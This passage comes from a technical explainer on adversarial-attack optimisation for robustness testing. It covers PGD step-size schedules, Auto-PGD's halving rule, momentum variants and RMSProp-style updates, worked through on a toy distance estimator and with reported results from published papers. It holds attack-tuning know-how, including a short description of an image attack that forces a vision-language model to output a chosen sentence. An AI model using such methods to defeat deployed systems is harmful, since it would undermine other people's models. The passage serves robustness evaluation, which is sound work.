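That run hits the peak exactly only because of where it started. The run from δ₁ = 0.01 still alternates after halving, between 0.05 and 0.07, where the gain is 0.45 m. The peak always lies between two points that are α apart, so the nearer point is at most α/2 away. In this example the gain falls short of its maximum by 100 times the squared distance from the peak, so the shortfall at the nearer point is at most 100(α/2)² = 25α². Halving the step therefore cuts the worst shortfall to a quarter, for example from 0.04 m at α = 0.04 to 0.01 m at α = 0.02. Taking more steps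 of the same size doesn't reduce it.

Smaller steps don't help with the second pixel, because its best value is at the edge of the box and clipping keeps it there. They help only with pixels whose best value lies inside the box, or whose slope changes sign as other pixels change. A schedule therefore helps little on a model that is nearly linear within the budget.

### Schedules fixed in advance

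The simplest schedules set every step size before the run begins. In the formulas below, T is the number of steps, t runs from 0 to T − 1, and α₀ is the first step size.

- **Tenfold drops:** αₜ = α₀ for the first half of the run, α₀/10 until three quarters of the way through, and α₀/100 after that.
- **Cosine decay from 2ε to 0:** αₜ = ε(1 + cos(πt/T)).
- **Square-root decay:** αₜ = α₀/√(t + 1).

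Gowal and colleagues usually start tuning an attack with the tenfold drops and α₀ = 0.1, and they replace the plain sign step with Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp-style scaling. In their experience, a schedule can offset some of the harm from masked gradients without many more steps. The right schedule depends on the optimiser, the model and the dataset, so they insist on tuning it for each case.

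Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) attribute the cosine rule to Ma and colleagues in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Early attacks on CIFAR-10 often kept the step at ε/4 throughout, and Antoniou and colleagues describe a general trend since then towards shrinking it. The cosine rule's steps are well above ε/4 for most of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the first 77 are larger than ε/4 and only the last 14 are smaller than ε/10.

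Square-root decay is a standard choice in optimisation theory. Its steps shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, roughly as 2α₀√T, so a long enough run can always cross the box. It is the only one of these rules that does not require knowing the number of steps in advance.

For a run of 100 steps, the rules compare as follows (α₀ is 2ε for the cosine rule):

| Schedule | Step at the halfway point | Last step | Farthest a pixel could travel |
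|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | α₀ | α₀ | 100α₀ |
| Tenfold drops | α₀/10 | α₀/100 | 52.75α₀ |
| Cosine | α₀/2 | about α₀/4,000 | 50.5α₀ |
| Square root | about α₀/7 | α₀/10 | 18.6α₀ |

A schedule can also shrink the step too soon. Suppose the two-pixel attack has only eight steps, and its step size starts at 0.04 and drops tenfold after the fourth and sixth steps. After four steps the first pixel is at 0.08. Two steps of 0.004 and two of 0.0004 bring it to 0.0712, and the run ends with a gain of about 0.447 m. Halving the step size after the fourth step would have produced a gain of 0.46 m on the fifth. A schedule fixed in advance cannot correct this because it doesn't depend on whether the objective is still rising.

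### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) so that evaluators would not have to choose a step size, only the number of iterations, N. Croce and Hein had noticed that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps do not give better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a fixed-step attack.

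Under an ℓ∞ budget, APGD works like this:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε. Take one projected sign step from the starting image, and store whichever of the two images has the higher objective as the best iterate.
2. From the current image x, take a sign step of size η and project it. Call the result z.
3. Move to x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x′), where x′ is the previous image, and project again. The term with x′ is momentum.
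4. If the new image has a higher objective than the best iterate, store it as the new best iterate.
5. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, test two conditions. If either holds, halve η and continue from the best iterate. Otherwise, carry on from the current image with the same η.

A step of 2ε is as wide as the box, so it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one of its limits in z. Croce and Hein intend the large early steps to explore the box and the smaller later ones to refine the best point found.

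The first condition for halving the step size is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Croce and Hein call this threshold ρ. An attack that circles a peak typically raises the objective on about half of its steps, so it meets this condition.

The other condition covers cycles that the 75% rule would miss. It holds if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best objective value has not improved since. For example, if the objective repeatedly makes three small rises and then one large fall, exactly 75% of the steps raise it, so the first condition does not hold even though the attack is making no progress. Because the second condition requires an unchanged step size, it cannot halve the step at two checkpoints in a row.

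The checkpoints are at fractions p of the run, rounded up to whole iterations. They begin with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and continue with

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max{pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06}.

Each gap between checkpoints is shorter than the last by 0.03 of the total iterations, until it reaches the minimum of 0.06. For 100 iterations, this gives checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack keeps its initial step size past iteration 22 only if it raised the objective on at least 17 of the first 22 steps. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint moves to 220, so a larger budget also lengthens the exploration.

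Even if APGD halves its step at every checkpoint, it reaches ε/4 only after iteration 57, while a fixed-step attack at ε/4 uses that size from the start.

The two-pixel example shows the halving rule at work. Leave out momentum to keep the arithmetic short, start at the clean image, and increase the predicted distance over 100 iterations. The first pixel then alternates at every step size, so the attack halves its step at each checkpoint:

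| Iterations | Step size | First pixel alternates between | Best gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 0.2 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.30 m |
| 23–41 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.30 m |
| 42–57 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.45 m |
| 58–70 | 0.025 | 0.05 and 0.075 | 0.45 m |
| 71–80 | 0.0125 | 0.05 and 0.0625 | 0.459 m |
| 81–87 | 0.00625 | 0.0625 and 0.05625 | 0.459 m |
| 88–93 | 0.003125 | 0.0625 and 0.059375 | 0.460 m |

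The run exceeds the fixed-step attack's 0.42 m without anyone choosing a suitable step size, but it is slow. A well-chosen step of 0.04, halved once, reaches the same gain in five iterations. APGD runs 41 iterations with steps far too large for this problem, because it is designed to also handle problems where the best region lies on the other side of the box.

These rules don't require a classifier. On a model with one output, squared error and absolute error lead to the same step-size halvings, because APGD compares objective values only to see which is larger. They also give the same sign steps, and APGD's momentum adds up past moves instead of past gradients. The two objectives therefore produce identical runs from the same start, unless the error is exactly zero.

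The large first steps can also help a squared-error attack that starts on the wrong side of the reference output. For example, if the reference is 20 m and the two-pixel attack starts at (0.01, 0), the initial prediction is slightly above 20 m. Small steps would push it up, to an error of at most 0.46 m. APGD's first step goes to (0.1, 0.1), where the slope for the first pixel is negative. The second step takes the prediction below 20 m, and the attack then reaches the true worst case, an underestimate of 2.3 m. This happens with or without momentum, but it depends on the shape of this function, so large first steps do not replace running the attack in both directions.

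### The 2020 comparison with fixed steps

Croce and Hein first compared loss curves on digit and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. On 1,000 test images, they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. At every budget, APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD and almost always left the networks less accurate. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, while the fixed-step runs levelled off at lower losses.

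The larger comparison covered 43 classifiers from published defences against ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The six fixed-step attacks were PGD with and without APGD's momentum, each with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Croce and Hein ran every attack with three objectives: cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss, and their own difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which does not change when the logits are all multiplied by a constant.

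| Objective | Networks where APGD matched or beat the best of six | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Average accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The table includes PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 because, of the fixed-step versions, it most often gave the lowest accuracy. When Croce and Hein added six classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks, APGD with cross-entropy loss gave the lowest accuracy on 36 of 49 classifiers.

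The best of six is a demanding baseline. To get it, an evaluator would have to run all six versions on each network and pick the winner, which would take six times as much computation as APGD. However, most of APGD's wins were small. With cross-entropy, APGD won on 30 networks, tied on two and lost on 11. Half of the wins were by 0.25 percentage points or less, and the largest was by 1.91.

Five of the losses were by less than 0.1 points. The other six ranged from 2.2 to 6.8 points, and plain PGD with a step of 2ε was the best attack on all six networks. Croce and Hein think these defences probably distort the loss function so that ordinary gradient steps mislead the attack, which is a form of gradient masking. PGD with such a large step then works as a partly informed random search. APGD starts with the same step size but soon reduces it, which is a disadvantage when local gradients are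 misleading.

A few rows from the cross-entropy results show why the choice of step size matters. They cover two networks by Mądry and colleagues and one each by Mustafa and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Zhang and Xu. The figures are accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Best PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.81 | 44.56 |
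| Mądry, digits | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 | 90.29 | 89.40 |
| Mustafa, CIFAR-10 | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 | 5.57 | 4.48 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 | 68.88 | 69.36 |

On Mustafa and colleagues' network, an attack with a small fixed step leaves accuracy at 17%, but a large step lowers it to 4.4%, so the network's true accuracy under attack is at most 4.4%. On Chan and colleagues' network, the large step works poorly. No single fixed step works well on both networks, but APGD comes within 0.1 percentage points of the best result on each. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, any reasonable step size gives nearly the same accuracy.

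With cross-entropy, APGD gains an average of 0.84 points over PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, but six of the 43 networks account for more than 70% of the total gain. Across the other 37, the average gain is about 0.3 points. APGD is mainly useful as protection against a badly chosen step size, so an evaluator who has already tuned the step for the model should expect much less benefit from it.

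### How much of the gain comes from the schedule?

APGD differs from ordinary PGD in that it uses momentum, starts with a large step, halves the step size according to a rule, and returns to the best iterate. Momentum does not explain the remaining 0.84-point gap between APGD and PGD with momentum, because both attacks used the same amount. The other three changes were not tested separately, so the gap can be attributed only to their combination, not to the schedule alone.

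The effects of halving the step size and returning to the best iterate are hard to separate completely, because an attack that returned without changing its step size would largely repeat the path it had just taken. An evaluator could still test halving without the return, or the return with a cosine schedule in place of halving. Croce and Hein's tables include neither version.

Changing the objective made a larger difference than changing the step rule. With the same iterations and restarts, average accuracy under APGD fell from 54.00% with cross-entropy to 48.53% with DLR. A good schedule cannot compensate for an objective whose gradients carry little information. DLR cannot be applied to a distance estimator, which has no logits.

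*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a schedule more directly, on a model that answers questions about images. The attack tries to make the model produce one chosen sentence. With a fixed step size, the loss fell steadily at first and then fluctuated, so the attack kept switching between success and failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore divided the step size by ten after every 100 of their 300 iterations. Removing only this schedule reduced the success rate on the question used in the attack from 100% to 90%.

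This result isolates the effect of the schedule, but only for one model and one target sentence. Wang and colleagues describe the basic attack as returning the image from its last step. If their own attack does the same, some of the ten points may come from runs that reached a successful image and then moved away from it. Storing the best iterate could have recovered those successes without any schedule.

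APGD's constants have hardly changed since 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence with the default settings of AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein built around APGD, and lists the same values for the first step, ρ and the checkpoints. In separate PGD runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100. Those runs varied the number of steps but not the rule for their size, so they don't show how much a schedule helps.

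Accuracy and success rate capture only part of a schedule's effect, because a higher loss changes them only when it moves an image across the decision boundary. For a distance estimator, the last 0.04 m in the two-pixel example counts in full toward the error. The loss curves are the closest match to this case, and in them APGD reached a higher loss at every budget. This is a reason to expect a more consistent benefit on regression models, but the size of that benefit in metres or pixels has to be measured on those models.

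## What does momentum add?

A plain sign step depends only on the gradient at the current image. Momentum also uses earlier steps, so a pixel that has risen for several steps tends to keep rising even if its gradient briefly changes sign. Attacks use momentum in two forms, which can behave differently near a peak.

### Two ways of using past steps

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running sum g of past gradients, which starts at zero, and steps along the sign of that sum:

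gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ)/‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients get. With μ = 0 the method is the basic iterative method, and with μ = 1, Dong and colleagues' usual setting, every past gradient has the same weight as the current one.

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because they noticed that gradients vary a lot in size from one iteration to the next. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the momentum term therefore adds up the directions of the gradients instead of their raw values, which prevents strong oscillation.

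On a regression model with one output, MI-FGSM's normalisation cancels the factor 2|f − r| by which the squared-error and absolute-error gradients differ, so both objectives again give the same attack. The normalisation also makes a squared-error attack measured from the clean prediction fail at its first step. MI-FGSM starts at the clean image, where that attack's gradient is zero, so normalising it divides zero by zero.

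The other form is the one inside APGD, which moves from the current image x to

Π( x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x′) ),

where z is the ordinary sign step and x′ the previous image. Croce and Hein include the last term because APGD's early steps are very large, and they want each move to keep some of the direction of the one before.

Summing past gradients and adding part of the previous step to the current one are the same method when the step size is constant and there is no sign function or projection. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sign, clipping and normalisation break this equivalence, so convergence results for ordinary momentum do not apply to MI-FGSM.

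In MI-FGSM, momentum affects only the direction in which a pixel moves, and the distance is always α unless clipping shortens it. In APGD, momentum also affects the distance. For example, a pixel that has just moved up by a full step η and now has a negative slope moves down by 0.75η − 0.25η, or half a step. Older steps have little effect in APGD, since the latest two sign steps account for about 94% of each move away from the edges of the box.

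The forms also differ at the edge of the box. While clipping holds a pixel there, MI-FGSM's sum can keep growing, so the pixel may stay at the edge for several steps after its slope has changed sign. In APGD, a pixel held at the edge didn't move in the previous step, so momentum doesn't delay its return.

### Looking ahead

Nesterov momentum changes where the attack computes the gradient. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019), the attack first jumps to xₜ + αμgₜ, roughly where the accumulated gradient would take the image. It computes the gradient there, adds it to the sum as in MI-FGSM, and steps from xₜ. If the slope reverses just ahead, the attack can respond before it gets there, and each step still requires one gradient evaluation.

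The length of the look-ahead jump depends on how the gradient is normalised. In an image with 100,000 pixel values, the entries of an ℓ1-normalised gradient have an average absolute value of 1/100,000. After ten steps, the jump therefore changes pixel values by at most α/10,000 on average. Dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value, instead of the sum of its absolute values, would make the jump 100,000 times longer but leave the sign steps of MI-FGSM unchanged. Evaluators who use Nesterov momentum should check which normalisation the code uses.

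### Momentum on the two-pixel example

This example applies MI-FGSM to the distance estimator from the earlier sections, d = 20 + 12δ₁ − 100δ₁² + δ₂, with a limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel. The attack starts from the clean image with μ = 1 and a step of 0.04, and its objective is the predicted distance. The initial gradient is (12, 1), which has an ℓ1 norm of 13, so the first term in the momentum sum for δ₁ is 12/13, or about 0.92.

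| Step | Normalised slope for δ₁ | Running sum for δ₁ | δ₁ after the step | δ₂ after the step | Increase in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 m |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 m |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 m |
| 4 | −0.89 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 m |
| 5 | −0.89 | −0.85 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.46 m |
| 6 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 m |

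After step 2 the first pixel is past its best value of 0.06 and its slope is negative, but the sum is still positive. The pixel therefore moves on to 0.1 and stays there for another step. At step 5 the sum turns negative and the pixel moves to 0.06. The slope there is zero, but the sum isn't, so the next step moves the pixel away again. From then on the pixel is at 0.06 after every odd-numbered step and at 0.02 or 0.1 after every even-numbered one.

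Plain PGD with the same step never got above 0.42 m. Momentum did better because clipping at 0.1 happened to shift the first pixel onto the values 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, one of which is the best value, so the result doesn't show that momentum is better at finding peaks. With μ = 0.5, each new slope outweighs the sum of the old ones, and the run follows the same path as plain PGD. Nesterov momentum with μ = 1 also follows that path, because its look-ahead reaches the negative slope one step earlier.

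With the step size fixed at 0.04, APGD's form of momentum reaches (0.06, 0.1) at step 3 because its first reversal is only half a step long. It does not stay there either, and the first pixel moves to 0.055 and then to about 0.084.

### Why the attack must keep the best iterate

MI-FGSM, as Dong and colleagues define it, returns the image from the last step. In the two-pixel example, a ten-step run would return an image with a gain of 0.30 m, although three earlier steps had reached 0.46 m. Plain PGD would return one with a gain of 0.42 m. An evaluator who compared the last images would therefore conclude that momentum weakens the attack, but one who compared the best iterates would conclude that it strengthens it.

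Plain PGD can also end below the best value it reached, but momentum makes this more likely because it can carry an image past a peak even where the slope is zero. A classification test may not show this drop, but with a distance estimator the reported error falls by the full amount, from 0.46 m to 0.30 m.

Keeping the best iterate takes almost no extra computation. Each gradient evaluation already computes the objective at the current image, so only the final image needs an extra forward pass. When attacking a batch, an evaluator needs to track the best iterate separately for each image, because the images reach their highest errors at different steps.

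### Error on the attacked model and transfer to others

Papers often credit momentum with raising the error on the model whose gradients the attack uses and with improving transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model also causes errors on another. Transfer matters to an attacker who has no access to the target model. A developer who tests their own model with PGD needs only the higher error on that model.

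There is no reason to expect an attack that works well on one model to transfer to others. Dong and colleagues compare creating an adversarial example to training a model, with the attacked model as the training data and other models as the test data. A plain iterative attack can overfit by finding a local maximum of the loss that exists only in the attacked model. The resulting perturbation is good for evaluating that model but transfers poorly.

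Their experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly. They computed perturbations on each of four normally trained networks and tested them on all seven, three of which had been through adversarial training. The budget was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, with ten iterations and μ = 1. For perturbations computed on Inception v3, the percentages of images misclassified were:

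| Network tested | FGSM | Iterative, no momentum | Iterative, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (attacked) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (first) | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (second) | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
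| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Momentum roughly doubled the success rate on every network except the attacked one, where the rate was already at its maximum. When the attack was built on any of the other three source networks, momentum changed the success rate on the attacked network by at most 0.1 percentage points. Dong and colleagues write in their introduction that momentum raises success both on the attacked network and in transfer to other networks, but these results support only the claim about transfer.

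Their best evidence of momentum's effect on the attacked model comes from attacks on three networks at once. When they averaged the networks' losses, momentum raised the success rate on those networks by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. When they averaged the logits instead, the attack without momentum already succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, and adding momentum did not improve it.

Some of the transfer gain may come from larger perturbations. Dong and colleagues set the step to 1.6, the budget of 16 divided by the ten iterations, so a pixel reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. A single reversal leaves it at 12.8. They found that momentum makes successive moves more alike and suggest that the resulting increase in the perturbation's ℓ2 norm may help it transfer. Their comparison does not separate this effect from that of a better choice of direction.

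Lin and colleagues also found that momentum helped mainly when adversarial images were transferred to another model. On Inception v3, the model they attacked, plain iterative FGSM succeeded on 99.9% of images and their Nesterov attack on 100%. On Inception v4, the rates were 20.7% and 52.6%. They also report that Nesterov momentum transferred better than MI-FGSM for the same number of iterations. Later variants have also aimed to improve transfer, as the title of *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) suggests.

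### Momentum at matched step sizes

Croce and Hein's comparison is more useful for robustness testing because the networks were hard enough to attack that success rates could still rise. They ran PGD on 43 networks, with and without APGD's form of momentum, at each of the three fixed step sizes.

With cross-entropy loss and a step of ε/4, momentum lowered the average accuracy under attack from 55.02% to 54.84%. It made the attack stronger on 30 networks, made no difference on six, and made it weaker on seven, by no more than 0.06 points. The average drop of 0.18 points came mostly from the nine classifiers of handwritten digits, where accuracy fell by about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.1 on the other 34 networks. The other two objectives gave similar average drops, 0.18 points with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 0.27 with DLR.

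Momentum's effect depends on the step size. With cross-entropy, it added an average of about 0.1 points at ε/10 and 0.42 at 2ε. Momentum probably helps more at 2ε because it shortens reversals, which partly corrects a step that is too large. At that step size, it strengthened the attack on 33 networks but weakened it on nine, by as much as 6.7 points. The attack weakened most on the networks with suspected gradient masking, probably because momentum makes the large steps less random.

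Croce and Hein's loss curves, which are a better guide to regression, also differ between datasets. PGD without momentum reached a clearly lower loss than PGD with momentum on the digit networks, but the two behaved similarly on CIFAR-10.

### Does momentum still help when the step shrinks?

A decaying step size already reduces the overshooting that momentum can cause or correct, so the gain from using both may not equal the sum of their separate gains. APGD uses both, but Croce and Hein did not test it without momentum, so their results do not show how much momentum contributes when the step size decays.

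Long and colleagues prove convergence for a momentum attack whose step size shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The proof assumes a convex problem, but attacks on neural networks are not convex. Their experiments kept the step size constant, so they did not test the decay. Their attack also scales each pixel's update separately, as Adam does, instead of using the gradient's sign, and it changes the momentum weight during the run.

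Their method was slightly weaker than MI-FGSM on the attacked networks in all four cases, for example 96.5% versus 99.3% on ResNet-101. But it transferred better to adversarially trained networks in all 12 pairings, which is further evidence that transfer is a poor measure of strength against the attacked model.

All four groups tested classifiers, so none of their results isolates the effect of momentum on a regression model. A suitable test would run the same attack with μ = 0 and μ = 1, from the same starting points and with the same number of gradient evaluations, and compare the errors at the best iterates. The step size would need tuning separately for each version, since momentum can compensate for a poor choice. If the model is nearly linear within the budget, the errors should not differ, because when the signs of the gradient's components never change, the sign steps are the same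 with or without MI-FGSM's momentum.

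## What do RMSProp-style updates change?

Plain PGD can keep stepping over a peak inside the box because its sign steps never shorten. Steps proportional to the gradient would shorten near a peak, but pixels with small slopes would then hardly move. RMSProp-style updates reduce both problems by comparing each pixel's slope with its slopes earlier in the run.

### The update and its relatives

The attack keeps a running average v of each pixel's squared slopes, starting from zero. At step t, counting from 1, it computes the gradient g and then, separately for every pixel,

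v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

v̂ = v/(1 − βᵗ)

x ← Π( x + α · g/(√v̂ + c) ).

The square root of v̂ is the root-mean-square (RMS) of the pixel's slopes so far, with recent slopes counting most. The decay β sets how fast old slopes fade. With β = 0.9, a slope from ten steps ago has about a third of the weight of the current one. The second line, the bias correction, divides by 1 − βᵗ because v starts at zero, which makes the early averages too low. The stabilising constant c, often about 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

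If a pixel's slope stays the same, the ratio g/√v̂ is 1 or −1 and the pixel moves by α, as it would under a sign step. If the slope drops to a tenth of its recent level, the pixel moves by about a tenth of α. The ratio has no units, so α is still a distance in pixel values. The method stores one more array the size of the image but needs no extra gradient evaluations.

AdaGrad, which predates RMSProp, gives every past slope the same weight. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of AdaGrad for attacks that divides each pixel's current slope by the root of the plain average of all its squared slopes, and shrinks the step size to α/√t. The two factors of √t cancel, so a pixel moves by α times its current slope, divided by the root of the sum of all its squared slopes. That sum never falls, so the number multiplying the slope never grows. In network training, AdaGrad's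 long memory keeps it from adapting to local changes in the function, so RMSProp replaces the plain average with one that gives older slopes less weight.

Adam combines RMSProp with momentum. It replaces the current gradient in the numerator with a running average of past gradients, and corrects that average in the same way for starting at zero.

### The sign step as a special case

With β = 0 and c = 0, the average v is the current squared slope, so √v̂ = |g| and the pixel moves by α · g/|g| = α · sign(g). Sign-step PGD is therefore RMSProp without averaging over earlier slopes. The two differ only when the slope is exactly zero, where the formula gives 0/0 and the sign convention gives 0.

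In 2023, Tao and colleagues derived the basic iterative method from AdaGrad by replacing AdaGrad's average with the current squared gradient divided by t, which cancels its shrinking step size. In 2025, they derived the sign step from the ordinary projected gradient method by letting the current gradient alone set each pixel's step size.

At the other extreme, as β approaches 1, the bias-corrected average weights all past slopes equally and becomes the plain average that AdaGrad uses. RMSProp therefore lies between sign steps and steps scaled by the whole gradient history. If the model is nearly linear within the budget, slopes hardly change, so bias-corrected RMSProp and sign steps produce almost the same attack.

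### RMSProp on the two-pixel example

This example again uses the distance estimator d = 20 + 12δ₁ − 100δ₁² + δ₂, with a limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel. The attack starts from the clean image and increases the predicted distance, using β = 0.9, bias correction and α = 0.04.

At the first step, the RMS slope equals the current slope, so both pixels move to 0.04. The first pixel's slope is now 4, and its RMS slope over the two steps is 8.75. Its second move is therefore 0.04 × 4/8.75, or about 0.018, which takes it to 0.058. The slope there is 0.34, so the third move is 0.002 and the pixel reaches 0.060. The second pixel's slope is always 1, so it moves by 0.04 each time and reaches its limit at the third step. The gain is then at its maximum of 0.46 m.

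The table compares this run with other updates from the same starting point. The raw-gradient update multiplies each slope by 0.005, and Adam uses the common decay rates of 0.9 for the gradients and 0.999 for their squares.

| Update | δ₁ after steps 1 to 4 | Steps for δ₂ to reach its limit | Best gain within four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, α = 0.04 | 0.040, 0.080, 0.040, 0.080 | 3 | 0.42 m |
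| Raw gradient, α = 0.005 | 0.060, 0.060, 0.060, 0.060 | 20 | 0.38 m |
| RMSProp, α = 0.04 | 0.040, 0.058, 0.060, 0.060 | 3 | 0.46 m |
| AdaGrad, α = 0.04 | 0.040, 0.053, 0.057, 0.059 | 4 | 0.46 m |
| Adam, α = 0.04 | 0.040, 0.075, 0.095, 0.099 | 3 | 0.42 m |

The raw gradient moves the first pixel to its peak in one step but takes 20 steps to move the second to its limit. A larger step size doesn't solve this, because the first pixel starts to oscillate at 0.01 or above. Adam's momentum carries the first pixel past the peak, and the pixel doesn't return to 0.062 until step 7.

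RMSProp gets close to the optimum here without a schedule, but it doesn't stay there. Near the peak at 0.06, each step multiplies the first pixel's distance from the peak by 1 − 8/√v̂, where √v̂ is the RMS slope. This shrinks the distance as long as the RMS slope is above 4. But the slopes near the peak are almost zero, and they pull the RMS slope below 4 from step 8 onwards. Each step then overshoots the peak and leaves the pixel farther from it than before. The error starts tiny and grows until the pixel hits its limit of 0.1 at step 17, where the gain is 0.30 m. At step 18 the pixel is at 0.007 and the gain is 0.18 m.

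An evaluator who stores the best iterate still gets 0.46 m, while one who returns the image from step 18 reports less than half that. AdaGrad avoids the problem in this example because its multiplier never grows. Tao and colleagues also allow the RMSProp average in their 2023 attack, but they keep the α/√t step size, which limits how far a pixel can jump late in the run.

### How implementation details change the step size

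Two attacks with the same nominal α can take steps of very different lengths. Without bias correction, the first average is v = (1 − β)g², so the first move is α/√(1 − β). This is about 3.2α with β = 0.9 and 10α with β = 0.99. In the two-pixel example, a nominal step of 0.04 becomes 0.126, so clipping puts both pixels at 0.1. The result is the FGSM step, which gains only 0.30 m.

Without bias correction, the steps start too long and shorten slowly. For a pixel with a constant slope and β = 0.9, ten uncorrected steps cover up to 17.3α instead of 10α, and the steps stay more than 10% too long until step 17. If such an attack beats sign steps with the same α, its advantage may come entirely from the longer steps and not from the scaling. The 2023 algorithm by Tao and colleagues starts the average at zero and, as written, has no bias correction.

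Bias correction prevents oversized steps only at the start of a run. The current slope g always contributes (1 − β)g² to the average, so no step can exceed α/√(1 − β), but a step can come close to that limit whenever a pixel's slope rises sharply after staying small for a while. This happened at step 18 of the two-pixel run, when the first pixel moved by 2.3α.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) instead start the running average at 1, so that the first step isn't oversized from dividing by a small number. But where a pixel's slope is well below 1, this means dividing by roughly 1, so the early steps are close to raw-gradient steps. With β = 0.9 and a slope of 0.0012, the starting value would outweigh the real slopes in the average for almost 130 steps.

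This choice is reasonable in their attack because the attack sets the initial step size separately for each image, so that a raw-gradient step changes the image by a chosen amount. The choice would work less well in PGD with one fixed step size α. It also makes the attack depend on units, because measuring a predicted distance in millimetres instead of metres multiplies every gradient by 1,000.

The effect of the stabilising constant also depends on whether it is added inside the root or after it. A constant of 10⁻⁸ added after the root affects only slopes near 10⁻⁸ or below, but the same constant added inside the root, as in the 2025 algorithms by Tao and colleagues, affects slopes of up to about 10⁻⁴. Their momentum attack, AdaMI, first divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries. In an image with 100,000 pixel values, the entries then have an average size of 10⁻⁵, so a constant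 of 10⁻⁸ inside the root would shrink most of the first moves.

### Why clipping still works, but only for a box

An attack that starts from the clean image and takes T sign steps of size ε/T cannot leave the ℓ∞ box. Tao and colleagues point out that adaptive steps can leave the box, so the attack must project after each step.

When each pixel is scaled differently, the projection in theory also minimises a weighted distance, in which pixel i's squared displacement is multiplied by √v̂ᵢ. Under a per-pixel limit, this projection is still ordinary clipping. The weighted distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and each pixel has its own limits, so the attack can minimise each term separately. A positive weight doesn't change where a term is smallest, so the best value for each pixel is still the nearest one within its limits.

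An ℓ2 budget limits the pixels jointly, and the usual projection no longer matches RMSProp's per-pixel scaling because it shortens the whole perturbation without changing its direction. Take a linear model whose output changes by 12δ₁ + δ₂, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The slopes are constant, so RMSProp moves both pixels equally at every step. The projection preserves that direction, and the attack ends at (0.071, 0.071) with a gain of 0.92. The best point is (0.0997, 0.0083), with a gain of 1.20.

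Taking more steps or smaller ones does not help, because the attack has converged to the wrong point. Correcting this would require the weighted projection, which has no simple formula for a ball and needs a small numerical search at each step. The normalised-gradient step avoids the problem and, for a linear model, points directly at the optimum.

### Squared and absolute error no longer agree

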